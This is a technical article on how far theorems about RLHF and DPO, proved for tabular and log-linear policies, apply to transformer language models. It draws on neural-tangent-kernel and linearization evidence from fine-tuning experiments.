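# How far theory proved for log-linear policies transfers to transformer language models

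## What log-linear and tabular policies are, and how a transformer differs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers start with a model that already writes fluent text, usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to reproduce given responses. They collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask people which is better, fit a reward model to the answers, and train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in May 2023, trains the language model on the same comparisons without a separate reward model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

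Theorists have proved much about both methods, including how many comparisons they need and when they should agree. Many of these proofs concern models far simpler than the ones developers train. In some, every possible response has its own adjustable score. In others, the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) calls this second assumption standard in the theory of reinforcement learning, RLHF and DPO. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, fit neither description, though the mathematics does match them in part. Whether the theorems still describe them is mostly an empirical question.

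### The objective and its optimum

A policy, in this literature, is a language model seen as a rule that gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$. Theorists suppose that each response also has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, which nobody observes. What people reveal is which of two responses they prefer, and the usual model of those choices comes from Bradley and Terry (1952):

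$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

With a reward gap of 1, people pick the higher-reward response about 73% of the time; with a gap of 3, they pick it about 95% of the time. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap, so we can't recover that constant from comparisons.

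RLHF then looks for a policy with high reward that stays near a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model after SFT:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r^*(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The number $\beta>0$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

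This problem has an exact solution. Lambert's derivation expands the KL term, divides by $\beta$ and adds and subtracts the log of a normalizing constant $Z(x)$. For each prompt the objective becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta}$ over all responses. The policy appears only in the KL term, which is smallest when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescaled to sum to one.

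Suppose the reference gives probability 0.9 to an answer with reward 0 and probability 0.1 to an answer with reward 1. The optimum gives the second answer a probability of about 0.45 at $\beta=0.5$ and more than 0.999 at $\beta=0.1$. An answer with probability zero under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward.

The derivation maximizes over all distributions on responses, so a particular family of models may not contain $\pi^*$. Theorists call the problem realizable if the family contains $\pi^*$ and misspecified otherwise.

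### Tabular and log-linear policies

A tabular policy has a separate score $\theta_{x,y}$ for every prompt and response:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\theta_{x,y}}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\theta_{x,y'}}}.$$

A tabular policy, which has a separate score for each response to each prompt, can represent any distribution that gives every response some probability, so realizability holds automatically. It cannot generalize, because raising one score does not change the others. The probabilities of other responses to the same prompt shift only because they must all sum to one. Such a policy would also be impossible to store for real text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), a single prompt has about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens.

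A log-linear policy replaces the table with a feature map $\phi(x,y)$, a fixed function that turns a prompt and response into a vector of $d$ numbers, and trains one weight vector $\theta$ for all of them:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\theta^\top\phi(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\theta^\top\phi(x,y')}}.$$

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses this form, with feature vectors of length at most 1 and a bound on the length of $\theta$. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) multiplies the exponential by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ and divides the score by $\beta$, so that zero weights give the reference policy. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, a September 2026 paper on distillation, also starts from a frozen reference and trains only the weights on fixed features, so the simplification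 remains in use.

In the version that includes the reference policy, realizability holds if the true reward is linear in the features, $r^*(x,y)=\theta^{*\top}\phi(x,y)$, because the optimum $\pi^*$ is then the member of the family with weights $\theta^*$. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) describes the tabular policy as the special case in which each prompt–response pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others.

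### Why DPO becomes logistic regression

DPO starts by reading the formula for the optimum backwards. Taking logs and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r^*(x,y)=\beta\,\Big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\log Z(x)\Big].$$

The last term is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every response, but it depends only on the prompt. Subtract the rewards of two responses to one prompt and it disappears. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry model, and replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with a trainable $\pi_\theta$, gives the loss for a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$:

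$$L(\theta)=-\log\sigma(u_\theta),\qquad u_\theta=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the implicit reward, and DPO fits it to the comparisons as if it were a reward model. Nothing so far depends on the form of the policy.

For a log-linear policy there is a further cancellation. Each $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ equals $\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$ minus the log of the policy's own normalizer, and both responses share that normalizer. With $\Delta\phi=\phi(x,y^+)-\phi(x,y^-)$,

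$$u_\theta=\beta\,\theta^\top\Delta\phi-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

The second term is a known constant for each pair, so fitting the policy is logistic regression with a fixed offset. Logistic regression is the textbook method for predicting a yes-or-no label from a weighted sum of inputs. Nika and colleagues give the same reduction, though their printed offset lacks the factor $\beta$. When the reference is log-linear too, with weights $\theta_{\text{sft}}$, the offset can be absorbed into the weights. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) states as a proposition that the preference labels follow a logistic regression whose inputs are the feature differences and whose true parameter is $\beta(\theta^*-\theta_{\text{sft}})$.

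This is a large simplification. The loss is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a poor local minimum. Each pair pushes the weights along its own $\Delta\phi$, and that direction stays the same from the first step to the last. The effect on every other response is just as easy to write down. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on one pair changes the score of any other response $(x',y')$ by

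$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-u_\theta)\;\phi(x',y')^\top\Delta\phi,$$

which is zero in the tabular case unless the other response is one of the two in the pair.

The curvature of the loss shows what a more general policy would add. Write $g=\nabla_\theta u_\theta$ for the direction in which a pair pushes the weights. Then the matrix of second derivatives is

$$\sigma(u_\theta)\,\sigma(-u_\theta)\,gg^\top-\sigma(-u_\theta)\,\nabla^2_\theta u_\theta.$$

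The term containing $gg^\top$ is positive semidefinite. For a log-linear policy, $g=\beta\Delta\phi$ is constant in $\theta$, so $\nabla^2_\theta u_\theta$ is zero. For a neural network, $\nabla^2_\theta u_\theta$ is generally nonzero, and convexity is generally lost. Han and colleagues prove their bounds for scores that are any smooth function of the weights, but they assume that the policy class is realizable and that the comparisons can identify its parameters.

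### Where a transformer agrees

A transformer produces a response one token at a time. At each step, its layers turn the text so far into a vector, the hidden state $h$. An output matrix (also called the un-embedding) holds one vector $e_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the model gives $v$ a probability proportional to $\exp(h^\top e_v)$. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes this standard architecture.

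If we freeze every layer except the output matrix, the hidden state $h$ is a fixed function of the text, and each next-token distribution is exactly log-linear, with the entries of the output matrix as weights. The feature vector has one block for each token in the vocabulary. To represent a particular token, it holds $h$ in that token's block and zeros everywhere else. With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the feature vector has about 524 million entries, so even this restricted model has far more weights than most preference datasets have comparisons.

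If we instead hold the output matrix fixed, the gap in log-probability between two candidate next tokens is linear in the hidden state, $h^\top(e_{y^+}-e_{y^-})$, because both tokens share one normalizer. *MetaSteer* (2026) derives this single-token identity and uses it to describe the effect of DPO on hidden states. The theorems need a different linearity. The score is a product of $h$ and $e_v$, so it is linear in either one when the other is fixed, but not when training changes both.

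### Where a transformer departs

For a response of many tokens, log-probabilities add up. With frozen layers and output weights $\theta$,

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_t\theta^\top\phi(x,y_{\le t})-\sum_t\log Z_t(x,y_{<t};\theta).$$

Each token now has its own normalizer, which depends on the tokens before it. Two responses share these normalizers only up to the point where their texts diverge. After that the normalizers no longer cancel, so $u_\theta$ contains the difference between two sums of log-normalizers. Each sum is convex in $\theta$, but their difference need not be convex or concave. DPO on the output layer alone, with every feature frozen, is therefore not logistic regression when responses are longer than one token. SFT on the same layer stays convex because its loss contains only one such sum, with a positive sign.

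Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, make the contrast precise. The RLHF optimum has one normalizer per prompt, while a token-by-token model has a running total that depends on the path through the response. They also show that the mismatch is harmless when scores are unrestricted. Any reward $r$ over partial responses, with the reference policy's log-probability folded in and $\beta=1$, converts exactly into next-token scores $q$ through the recursion

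$$q(s,v)=r(s,v)+\log\sum_{v'}e^{q(s\oplus v,\,v')},$$

where $s$ is the text so far and $s\oplus v$ is that text with token $v$ added; for the token that ends a response, $q=r$. A token's score must therefore include the value of everything that could follow it. For a tabular policy this is only bookkeeping. For a log-linear policy it is a real constraint, because a log of a sum of exponentials is not usually a linear function of the features one started with.

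Foster and colleagues give a small example of how badly this can fail. The vocabulary has two tokens, 1 and 2, every response is two tokens long, $\beta=1$, and the reference policy gives all four responses equal probability. The response "2, 1" earns a reward of $2B$ and the other three earn $B$. These rewards are linear in the chosen features, so a log-linear policy over whole responses can represent the optimal policy, which gives "2, 1" probability $1/(1+3e^{-B})$, or about 99% when $B=\log 300\approx 5.7$. But both possible first tokens have the same feature vector, so a policy that is log-linear at each token must give them equal probability, whatever its weights. It can therefore never give "2, 1" a probability above one half. They adapted the proof from *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024), which showed that a token-level log-linear family may contain no policy that concentrates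 on a base model's most likely response, even when responses are only two tokens long.

The example is contrived. A real output layer has a separate vector for each token, so it could distinguish the two first tokens and fit this case. The constraint starts to limit the model when the number of different contexts greatly exceeds the dimension of the hidden state, as it normally does in a language model. Definitions of the token-level family also differ. Foster and colleagues allow separate weights at each position, whereas *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) uses one weight vector for all positions. The shared version is less flexible but closer to a transformer, which applies the same output matrix at every position.

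All of this assumes frozen layers, but developers usually train weights throughout the network, so the hidden states and the feature map change during training. The two settings are easy to confuse. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), for example, defines the policy's parameters as all the network's weights and biases, but names its model "linear softmax" after the final layer.

### The justification theorists give

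Foster and colleagues study log-linear policies as a starting point for the nonlinear case. They write that their definition is rich enough to cover sequence models with all but the last layer frozen, and they cite Malladi and colleagues (2023) for some evidence that post-training operates in a "lazy" or "kernel" regime. They say it is unclear how to extend their results to transformers.

The appeal to frozen layers is weaker than it looks. It is sound for one token at a time, but their main definition concerns whole responses, and their own two-token example separates the two families. The lazy regime would do more. If training moves the weights only a little from their starting point $\theta_0$, a first-order expansion may be accurate:

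$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\approx\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+(\theta-\theta_0)^\top\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x).$$

After rescaling to sum to one, the right-hand side is a log-linear policy over whole responses. Its features are the starting model's gradients across all layers, which account for the token normalizers to first order. The inner products of these gradients form the empirical neural tangent kernel, which determines how a training step on one input changes the output on another. This kernel stays nearly constant in the lazy regime. The case for transferring the theorems therefore depends mainly on whether fine-tuning stays close to this expansion, which experiments can check.

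Some researchers use the approximation as a tool without asking whether it is true. *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) linearizes the DPO objective at the last layer to choose which comparisons to collect. The method is useful if the chosen comparisons train a better model, even if the linear model predicts the trained policy poorly.

### What counts as a successful prediction

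A theorem about log-linear policies can predict a transformer's behavior more or less precisely. Nika and colleagues prove that, for log-linear policies under their assumptions, DPO falls short of its regularized objective by an amount proportional to $d/(\beta n)$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of comparisons. If a language model's shortfall at fixed $\beta$ halves whenever $n$ doubles, it matches the predicted rate. If the shortfall shrinks at some other rate, only the predicted direction is right, which is much weaker evidence for the theory because almost any account of learning predicts that more data helps. A theory can also rank methods correctly but get the size of the gap between them wrong. A correct ranking may be enough for a developer choosing an algorithm, but the theory's explanation for it could still be wrong.

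A log-linear model leaves the choice of features open, and with enough features some such model will reproduce almost any finite set of measurements. A fit made after the experiment is therefore weaker evidence than a prediction made before it, particularly a prediction with no constants left to adjust. Agreement with the theory in a model with frozen layers confirms the algebra, but only training the whole network tests whether the features stay fixed.

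Assumptions and conclusions also need separate checks. A transformer might stay in the lazy regime and still be misspecified, because the intended reward is not linear in the transformer's gradients. Or its features might change substantially while the predicted trend still holds, because the trend never depended on fixed features.

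## Does fine-tuning stay close to a linear model?

Whether fine-tuning stays close to a linear model depends on the kind of training and how long it lasts. In the most direct recent test, language models stayed close to their linear approximations after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether each answer is correct. After large-scale supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the approximation failed completely. The RLVR result may only reflect a short distance moved in training, since any smooth function looks linear over a short enough distance, and the experimenters did not report how far the models had moved.

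### A policy whose features are gradients

Write $z_v(s;\theta)$ for the logit of token $v$ after the text $s$, the score that sets the token's probability, and $\delta=\theta-\theta_0$ for the change in the weights since the start of fine-tuning. To first order,

$$z_v(s;\theta)\approx z_v(s;\theta_0)+\delta^\top\psi_v(s),\qquad \psi_v(s)=\nabla_\theta z_v(s;\theta_0).$$

If the starting model is also the reference policy, exponentiating and normalizing these logits gives

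$$\pi_{\text{lin}}(v\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid s)\,e^{\delta^\top\psi_v(s)}}{\sum_{v'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(v'\mid s)\,e^{\delta^\top\psi_{v'}(s)}}.$$

This is a log-linear policy over next tokens. The starting model fixes the features $\psi_v(s)$, and training sets $\delta$. Each trainable weight has one feature, so a model with 8 billion trainable weights has 8 billion features, which is a problem for bounds on how much data training needs.

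Many of the theorems need a policy that is log-linear over whole responses. Multiplying the token probabilities along a response $y$, and writing $s_t$ for the text before its $t$-th token, gives an exact identity:

$$\log\pi_{\text{lin}}(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\delta^\top\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)-\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{lin}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big).$$

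The first two terms on the right are the log-linear policy that the theorems assume. The last term comes from the token normalizers and adds up how far the linearized policy has moved from the reference at each step of the response, measured by KL divergence in nats (units based on natural logarithms). If this total differs between two responses to the same prompt, the policy is no longer log-linear over responses. A movement of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens, which changes the response's probability by a factor of about 2.7. A model can therefore pass a test of linearity on single tokens and still differ noticeably from the policies in the theorems, particularly when its responses are long.

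### Two conditions and how to measure them

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, state two conditions for a pretrained model to train in the lazy regime, which they call kernel behavior. The first is linearization: each training step changes the output $f$ by approximately the gradient of $f$ times the change in the weights. The second is fixed features: the gradient stays approximately what it was before training. When both hold, a gradient step of size $\eta$ on an input $\xi_t$ changes the output on any other input $\xi$ by

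$$f(\xi;\theta_t)-f(\xi;\theta_{t-1})\approx-\eta\,\chi_t\,K(\xi,\xi_t),\qquad K(\xi,\xi')=\nabla f(\xi;\theta_0)^\top\nabla f(\xi';\theta_0),$$

where $\chi_t$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The table $K$ is the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK). Anyone who computes it before training can, in principle, predict the whole run.

That formula applies to plain gradient descent, but developers mostly use Adam, which rescales each weight's step. Early in training, Adam roughly follows only the sign of each gradient entry, and Malladi and colleagues derive a modified kernel for that case. They also note a concurrent result that no kernel describes Adam in general, for example late in training with large batches.

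Experimenters measure closeness to these conditions in several ways, and the measures can disagree. For example, if training moves both weights of the model $f(x)=abx$ from 1 to 2, the output goes from $x$ to $4x$. The linear expansion around the starting weights predicts $3x$, so it misses a third of the change. Every entry of the kernel $(a^2+b^2)\,xx'$ quadruples, but the cosine similarity between the old and new kernels is exactly 1 because cosine similarity ignores scale. A kernel that grows uniformly acts like a larger learning rate, so a high cosine suggests that training follows the path a linear learner would take at a different speed, but it doesn't show that the expansion predicts the final model's outputs.

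### Early evidence from small classification tasks

Malladi and colleagues ran their experiments on RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-weight model that fills in masked words. They turned 14 classification tasks into fill-in-the-blank problems. To classify a film review, for instance, they appended "It was" and a blank, then compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". They fine-tuned on 16 or 64 examples per class, with five random training sets for each task, and found consistent kernel behavior on 8 of the 14 tasks.

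That count depends on thresholds the researchers set by hand. Regression with the eNTK had to reach at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance. The linearized model had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The kernel's entries had to change by less than 2.0 on average, relative to their starting values. This last threshold is very loose, since it allows an average change of almost 200%. On the four sentiment tasks, with plain gradient descent, the average change ranged from 14% to 97%, so the kernels were similar before and after training but hardly constant. The researchers say they chose the cutoffs for ease of presentation and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers.

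The linear approximation consistently failed on five tasks: TREC (classifying questions by type), MNLI, SNLI and QNLI (judging how two texts relate), and MPQA (judging whether a short phrase is positive). On MNLI with 64 examples per class, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 48.1% to 67.9%, while the linearized model reached only 55.1%. With 16 examples per class, the linearized model scored 43.6%, worse than the model before any fine-tuning.

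Their explanation is that the prompts for these tasks were poor. The TREC prompt was little more than a colon, and the MNLI prompt produced ungrammatical sentences when the answer was "Maybe". They also prove a theorem that fits this account. If pretrained models approach perfect performance on the prompted task without fine-tuning as their width grows, then fine-tuning satisfies both conditions in the limit of infinite width, because a model that is already good at a task needs only a small adjustment.

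This gives some reason to expect lazy training in RLHF, which starts from a model that already writes competent responses. But the analogy is loose, because learning to choose between "great" and "terrible" from a few dozen reviews is very different from learning to write a thousand-token answer from many thousands of comparisons.

### Reasoning models after RLVR and SFT

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested the approximation on publicly released reasoning models. For each model, they took the weights before and after training, computed the linearized logits at the final weights, and measured the KL divergence from the trained model to the linearized one. The RLVR models were trained with GRPO or its variant DAPO. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and rewards each response relative to the group's average.

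| Trained model | Training | Starting model | Weights left unchanged | KL divergence from the linearized model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 2.8% | 12.73 |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | Qwen3-8B-Base | 69.5% | 17.946 |
| GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO | Qwen3-8B-Base | 79.9% | 0.042 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | GRPO | DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 53.8% | 0.06 |
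| DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | GRPO | DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.5% | 0.125 |
| Polaris-4B-Preview | DAPO | Qwen3-4B | 79.3% | 0.052 |

At the SFT weights, the first-order expansion approximates the trained model worse than a uniform distribution over tokens does. Qwen models have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so the uniform distribution is at most $\log 150{,}000\approx 11.9$ nats from any model. Both SFT linearizations are further than that from the trained model.

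Two of the models started from Qwen3-8B-Base. The divergence was more than 400 times larger after SFT than after GRPO, so different starting points can't explain the contrast in that pair. The Klear model left a larger share of its weights unchanged than DeepScaleR or DeepCoder did, but its linearization still failed. The number of weights that changed therefore doesn't explain the contrast either, although Nguyen and colleagues suggest that RLVR models stay closer to their base models because they leave more weights unchanged.

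They also checked the features and found that the main directions in the hidden states rotated much less after RLVR than after SFT. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they computed the eNTK on 256 inputs, using gradients across the MLP layers (the blocks between attention layers). The relative changes in the kernel's entries clustered tightly around zero after reinforcement learning, but were widely spread and well away from zero after SFT.

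### Supervised training can also leave the kernel stable

SFT can stay close to a linear model. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the eNTK during supervised fine-tuning on financial, medical, legal and psychological tasks. The aim was to use the kernel at the start of training to choose helpful training examples, which only makes sense if the kernel changes little during training. Over ten epochs (passes through the data) on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the cosine similarity with the starting kernel was above 0.99 in most cases, and the lowest average was about 0.979.

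Most of those runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Similarities also stayed high without LoRA in a comparison on the financial task, where training all the weights of four models gave values between 0.985 and 0.999. A run of 50 epochs at an ordinary learning rate stayed near 0.999, but training diverged at a learning rate a hundred times larger.

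Wang and colleagues prove that when the cosine similarity is high, training can be described by the original kernel, with time rescaled, plus an error term. At a similarity of 0.99, the error is at most about 14% of the product of the original kernel's norm and the loss gradient's norm. This bound is reassuring for whatever the kernel learns quickly, but where the kernel learns slowly, its steps may be smaller than the error, and the original kernel may then predict little.

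In *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, Kowsher and Chen (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The weights moved by less than 1.1% of their norm in every group of parameters. They then compared kernels before and after a version of training that sends gradients through only 100 token positions. The similarity was 0.95 to 0.99 on BoolQ and 0.92 to 0.97 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. On ARC-Challenge, almost all of the change came in the first of four epochs.

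Kowsher and Chen built their kernel from inner products of hidden states, whereas the lazy-regime argument needs the eNTK, which uses gradients with respect to all the weights. Their kernel therefore applies most directly to a model that trains only a linear readout from frozen features. They found that the kernels at single token positions had an effective rank (the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest) between 1.5 and 5.2, so a few directions dominate. At an effective rank of 1.5, the largest direction alone would keep the cosine similarity at 0.8 or more even if every other direction changed completely. They say their results don't establish exact laziness, and they use the kernel theory to guide the design of a training method.

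The SFT results probably disagree because the training changed some models much more than others. DS-R1-Distill and Klear-Reasoner had learned to write long chains of reasoning, which their base models had not done in the same way. A few epochs on a sentiment task is a much smaller change. The measures also differ, since Nguyen and colleagues measured changes in individual kernel entries and predicted outputs, both of which are sensitive to scale. To separate the effects of the training objective and the amount of training, someone would have to train copies of one base model with SFT and RLVR until both had moved equally far from it, then compare their linearization errors.

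Like SFT, DPO trains on a fixed set of responses that the model may not have written. But it usually starts from a model that can already do the task, as most RLVR does, and its loss uses that model as a reference. None of the works discussed here measured the eNTK or the linearization error during DPO, or during RLHF with a learned reward model, so their results can't be applied to either method without further evidence.

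### Small errors and small movements

A divergence of 0.042 between a trained model and its linearization has to be compared with the trained model's divergence from its base model. If the trained model is 1 nat per token from its base, the linearization captures nearly all of what training did. If it is only 0.04 nats away, the base model is just as good an approximation, and the test provides no evidence about linearity.

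Nguyen and colleagues report the share of weights that changed and the rotation of the features. They give neither the KL divergence from the base model nor the distance between the two sets of weights, so the more useful ratio,

$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{lin}})}{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

remains unknown. The ratio matters because its two parts shrink at different rates. The error in the linearized logits is proportional to the square of the distance moved, and KL divergence is roughly quadratic in the difference between logits. Halving the movement therefore cuts the denominator by a factor of about 4 and the numerator by about 16. Any model passes the test if it moves little enough.

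They also show that the log-probabilities of individual tokens correlate closely between each RLVR model and its linearization, while the SFT models show little or no correlation. This comparison has the same problem, because two models that both resemble the base model will assign similar log-probabilities whether or not the linearization predicts what training changed. A correlation between the actual and predicted *changes* in log-probability would be more informative.

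The error also accumulates over a response. Their formula compares next-token distributions. If a divergence of 0.042 held throughout a 1,000-token response written by the trained model, the divergence over whole responses would be 42 nats, meaning the linearized model would on average underestimate the log-probability of the trained model's responses by 42 nats. That error is far too large for a theorem that relies on accurate probabilities for whole responses, though it might not matter for predicting average token-level behavior.

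Malladi and colleagues avoided part of this problem by measuring what fraction of the improvement from fine-tuning the linearized model recovered. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, the starting model scored 79.0%. With 64 examples per class, the linearized model scored 88.6% and the fine-tuned model 89.3%. The linear term therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement, 9.6 of 10.3 percentage points.

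### Would a linear learner find the same policy?

These tests evaluate the linear expansion at weights that ordinary, nonlinear training found. If the result matches the trained model, then a log-linear policy close to that model exists. This bears on realizability, but it does not show that training the log-linear policy from the start would find those weights. The gradients change during nonlinear training, and the small differences may push the network in directions that a linear learner would never take. In reinforcement learning the effect can compound, because the policy generates its own training data.

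Kernel regression is a more direct test because it trains a linear model on the gradients at the starting weights, without using the fine-tuned weights. Malladi and colleagues found that it performed comparably to fine-tuning on 12 of their 14 tasks. But in their appendix, which includes runs with 512 examples per class, the linear model fell further behind fine-tuning on some tasks as the data grew.

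| Task | Measure | Gap at 16 per class | Gap at 64 per class | Gap at 512 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | accuracy | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | F1 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| MNLI (inference) | accuracy | 6.2 | 8.3 | 11.0 |
| TREC (question type) | accuracy | 24.3 | 15.4 | 9.0 |

The gaps are the points by which fine-tuning with plain gradient descent beat the kernel. MRPC is the most troubling case because its gap grew with more data. It wasn't among the five failures, and with 16 examples per class the kernel was almost as good as fine-tuning. By 512, the network had learned things that the gradients at the start of fine-tuning did not capture well. Preference datasets are usually much larger than this, so agreement with few examples may be weak evidence about RLHF. The gap didn't grow on every task, and on TREC it shrank.

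Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tried to force fine-tuning into the linear regime. They added a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ on distance from the starting weights. Under squared loss and smoothness assumptions, they prove that after training time $t$

$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|\le 2L\,\|f_{\theta_0}(X)-Y\|\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda},$$

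where $L$ bounds how fast the outputs can change with the weights and $\|f_{\theta_0}(X)-Y\|$ is the starting model's error on the training data. With no penalty, this bound grows in proportion to $t$. With a penalty it levels off. Their bound on the difference between the network and its linear counterpart still grows with training time, however, so the penalty buys a longer period of guaranteed closeness without making it permanent.

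In their formulas, the linear model has its own trained weights, so this is the right comparison for finding where a linear learner would end up. They trained RoBERTa-base with LoRA on SST-2 and on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. On CoLA, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 10 cut the distance from the starting weights from 0.960 to 0.350 and the KL divergence between the two models from 0.210 to 0.138, with no real loss of accuracy. At $\lambda=50$, the divergence fell to 0.106, but accuracy dropped by about five points.

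On SST-2 the result was weaker. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5 cut the distance from 2.519 to 0.700, but the divergence rose slightly, from 0.540 to 0.560. It fell to 0.433 at $\lambda=10$ and 0.320 at $\lambda=50$. These divergences are large for a task with two classes. A classifier that is certain of its answer is 0.54 nats from one that gives the same answer a probability of only 58%. Keeping the weights close to their starting values brought the network closer to a linear model, but not very close, and moderate penalties did not help on this task.

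The KL penalty in RLHF also differs from the one Rahimi Afzal and colleagues used. The RLHF penalty limits how far the output probabilities move, but the weights can move a long way without changing the outputs much. A small KL divergence from the reference model therefore doesn't mean their theorem applies.

They also used the linear theory to make predictions before training. From 32 examples they computed the kernel's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue after a small constant is added to each, and expected a lower ratio to mean better performance. This worked roughly for comparing datasets when the trained layers were the same, but was much less useful for choosing layers within a dataset. On IMDb, a set of film reviews, the condition number varied more than 600-fold between choices of layers and matrices, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%.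 They attribute such mismatches partly to keeping a constant in the formula fixed when it should have changed with the number of trained parameters.

### Learning easy and hard problems

If the features stay fixed, the starting model should determine what is easy to learn. Under squared loss, training with a fixed kernel shrinks the error along each of the kernel's eigenvectors $i$ in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $\lambda_i$ is the eigenvalue. The network quickly learns the parts of the target that lie along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, and may take a very long time to learn the rest.

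Nguyen and colleagues first looked for this pattern in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They made some digits rarer than others in pretraining, then trained the network using GRPO with a reward of 1 for the correct digit. As the pretraining data became more uneven, the starting kernel lined up less well with the labels of the rare digits, and the network took longer to learn them. Networks that started from random weights did not show the same loss of coverage during reinforcement learning. The researchers call the effect primacy bias because what a network learns first limits what it learns later.

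They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the MATH dataset, discarded the problems that the trained model never solved, and sorted the rest into groups by how often it solved them. They trained a fresh copy of the starting model on each group. Accuracy rose clearly on the easy groups but barely on the hard ones, even for copies trained only on those problems.

Lazy training would explain this result, but a simpler possible explanation is that GRPO often gets no gradient from hard problems. GRPO compares each response with its group's average, and these runs used groups of 16 with no KL penalty, so a group gives no gradient if all its responses are wrong. For a problem the model solves 1% of the time, that happens in about 85% of groups. A tabular policy, which has no shared features, would also learn such problems slowly. The digit experiment is better evidence that features play a role because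 it measured the kernel's alignment with the labels directly.

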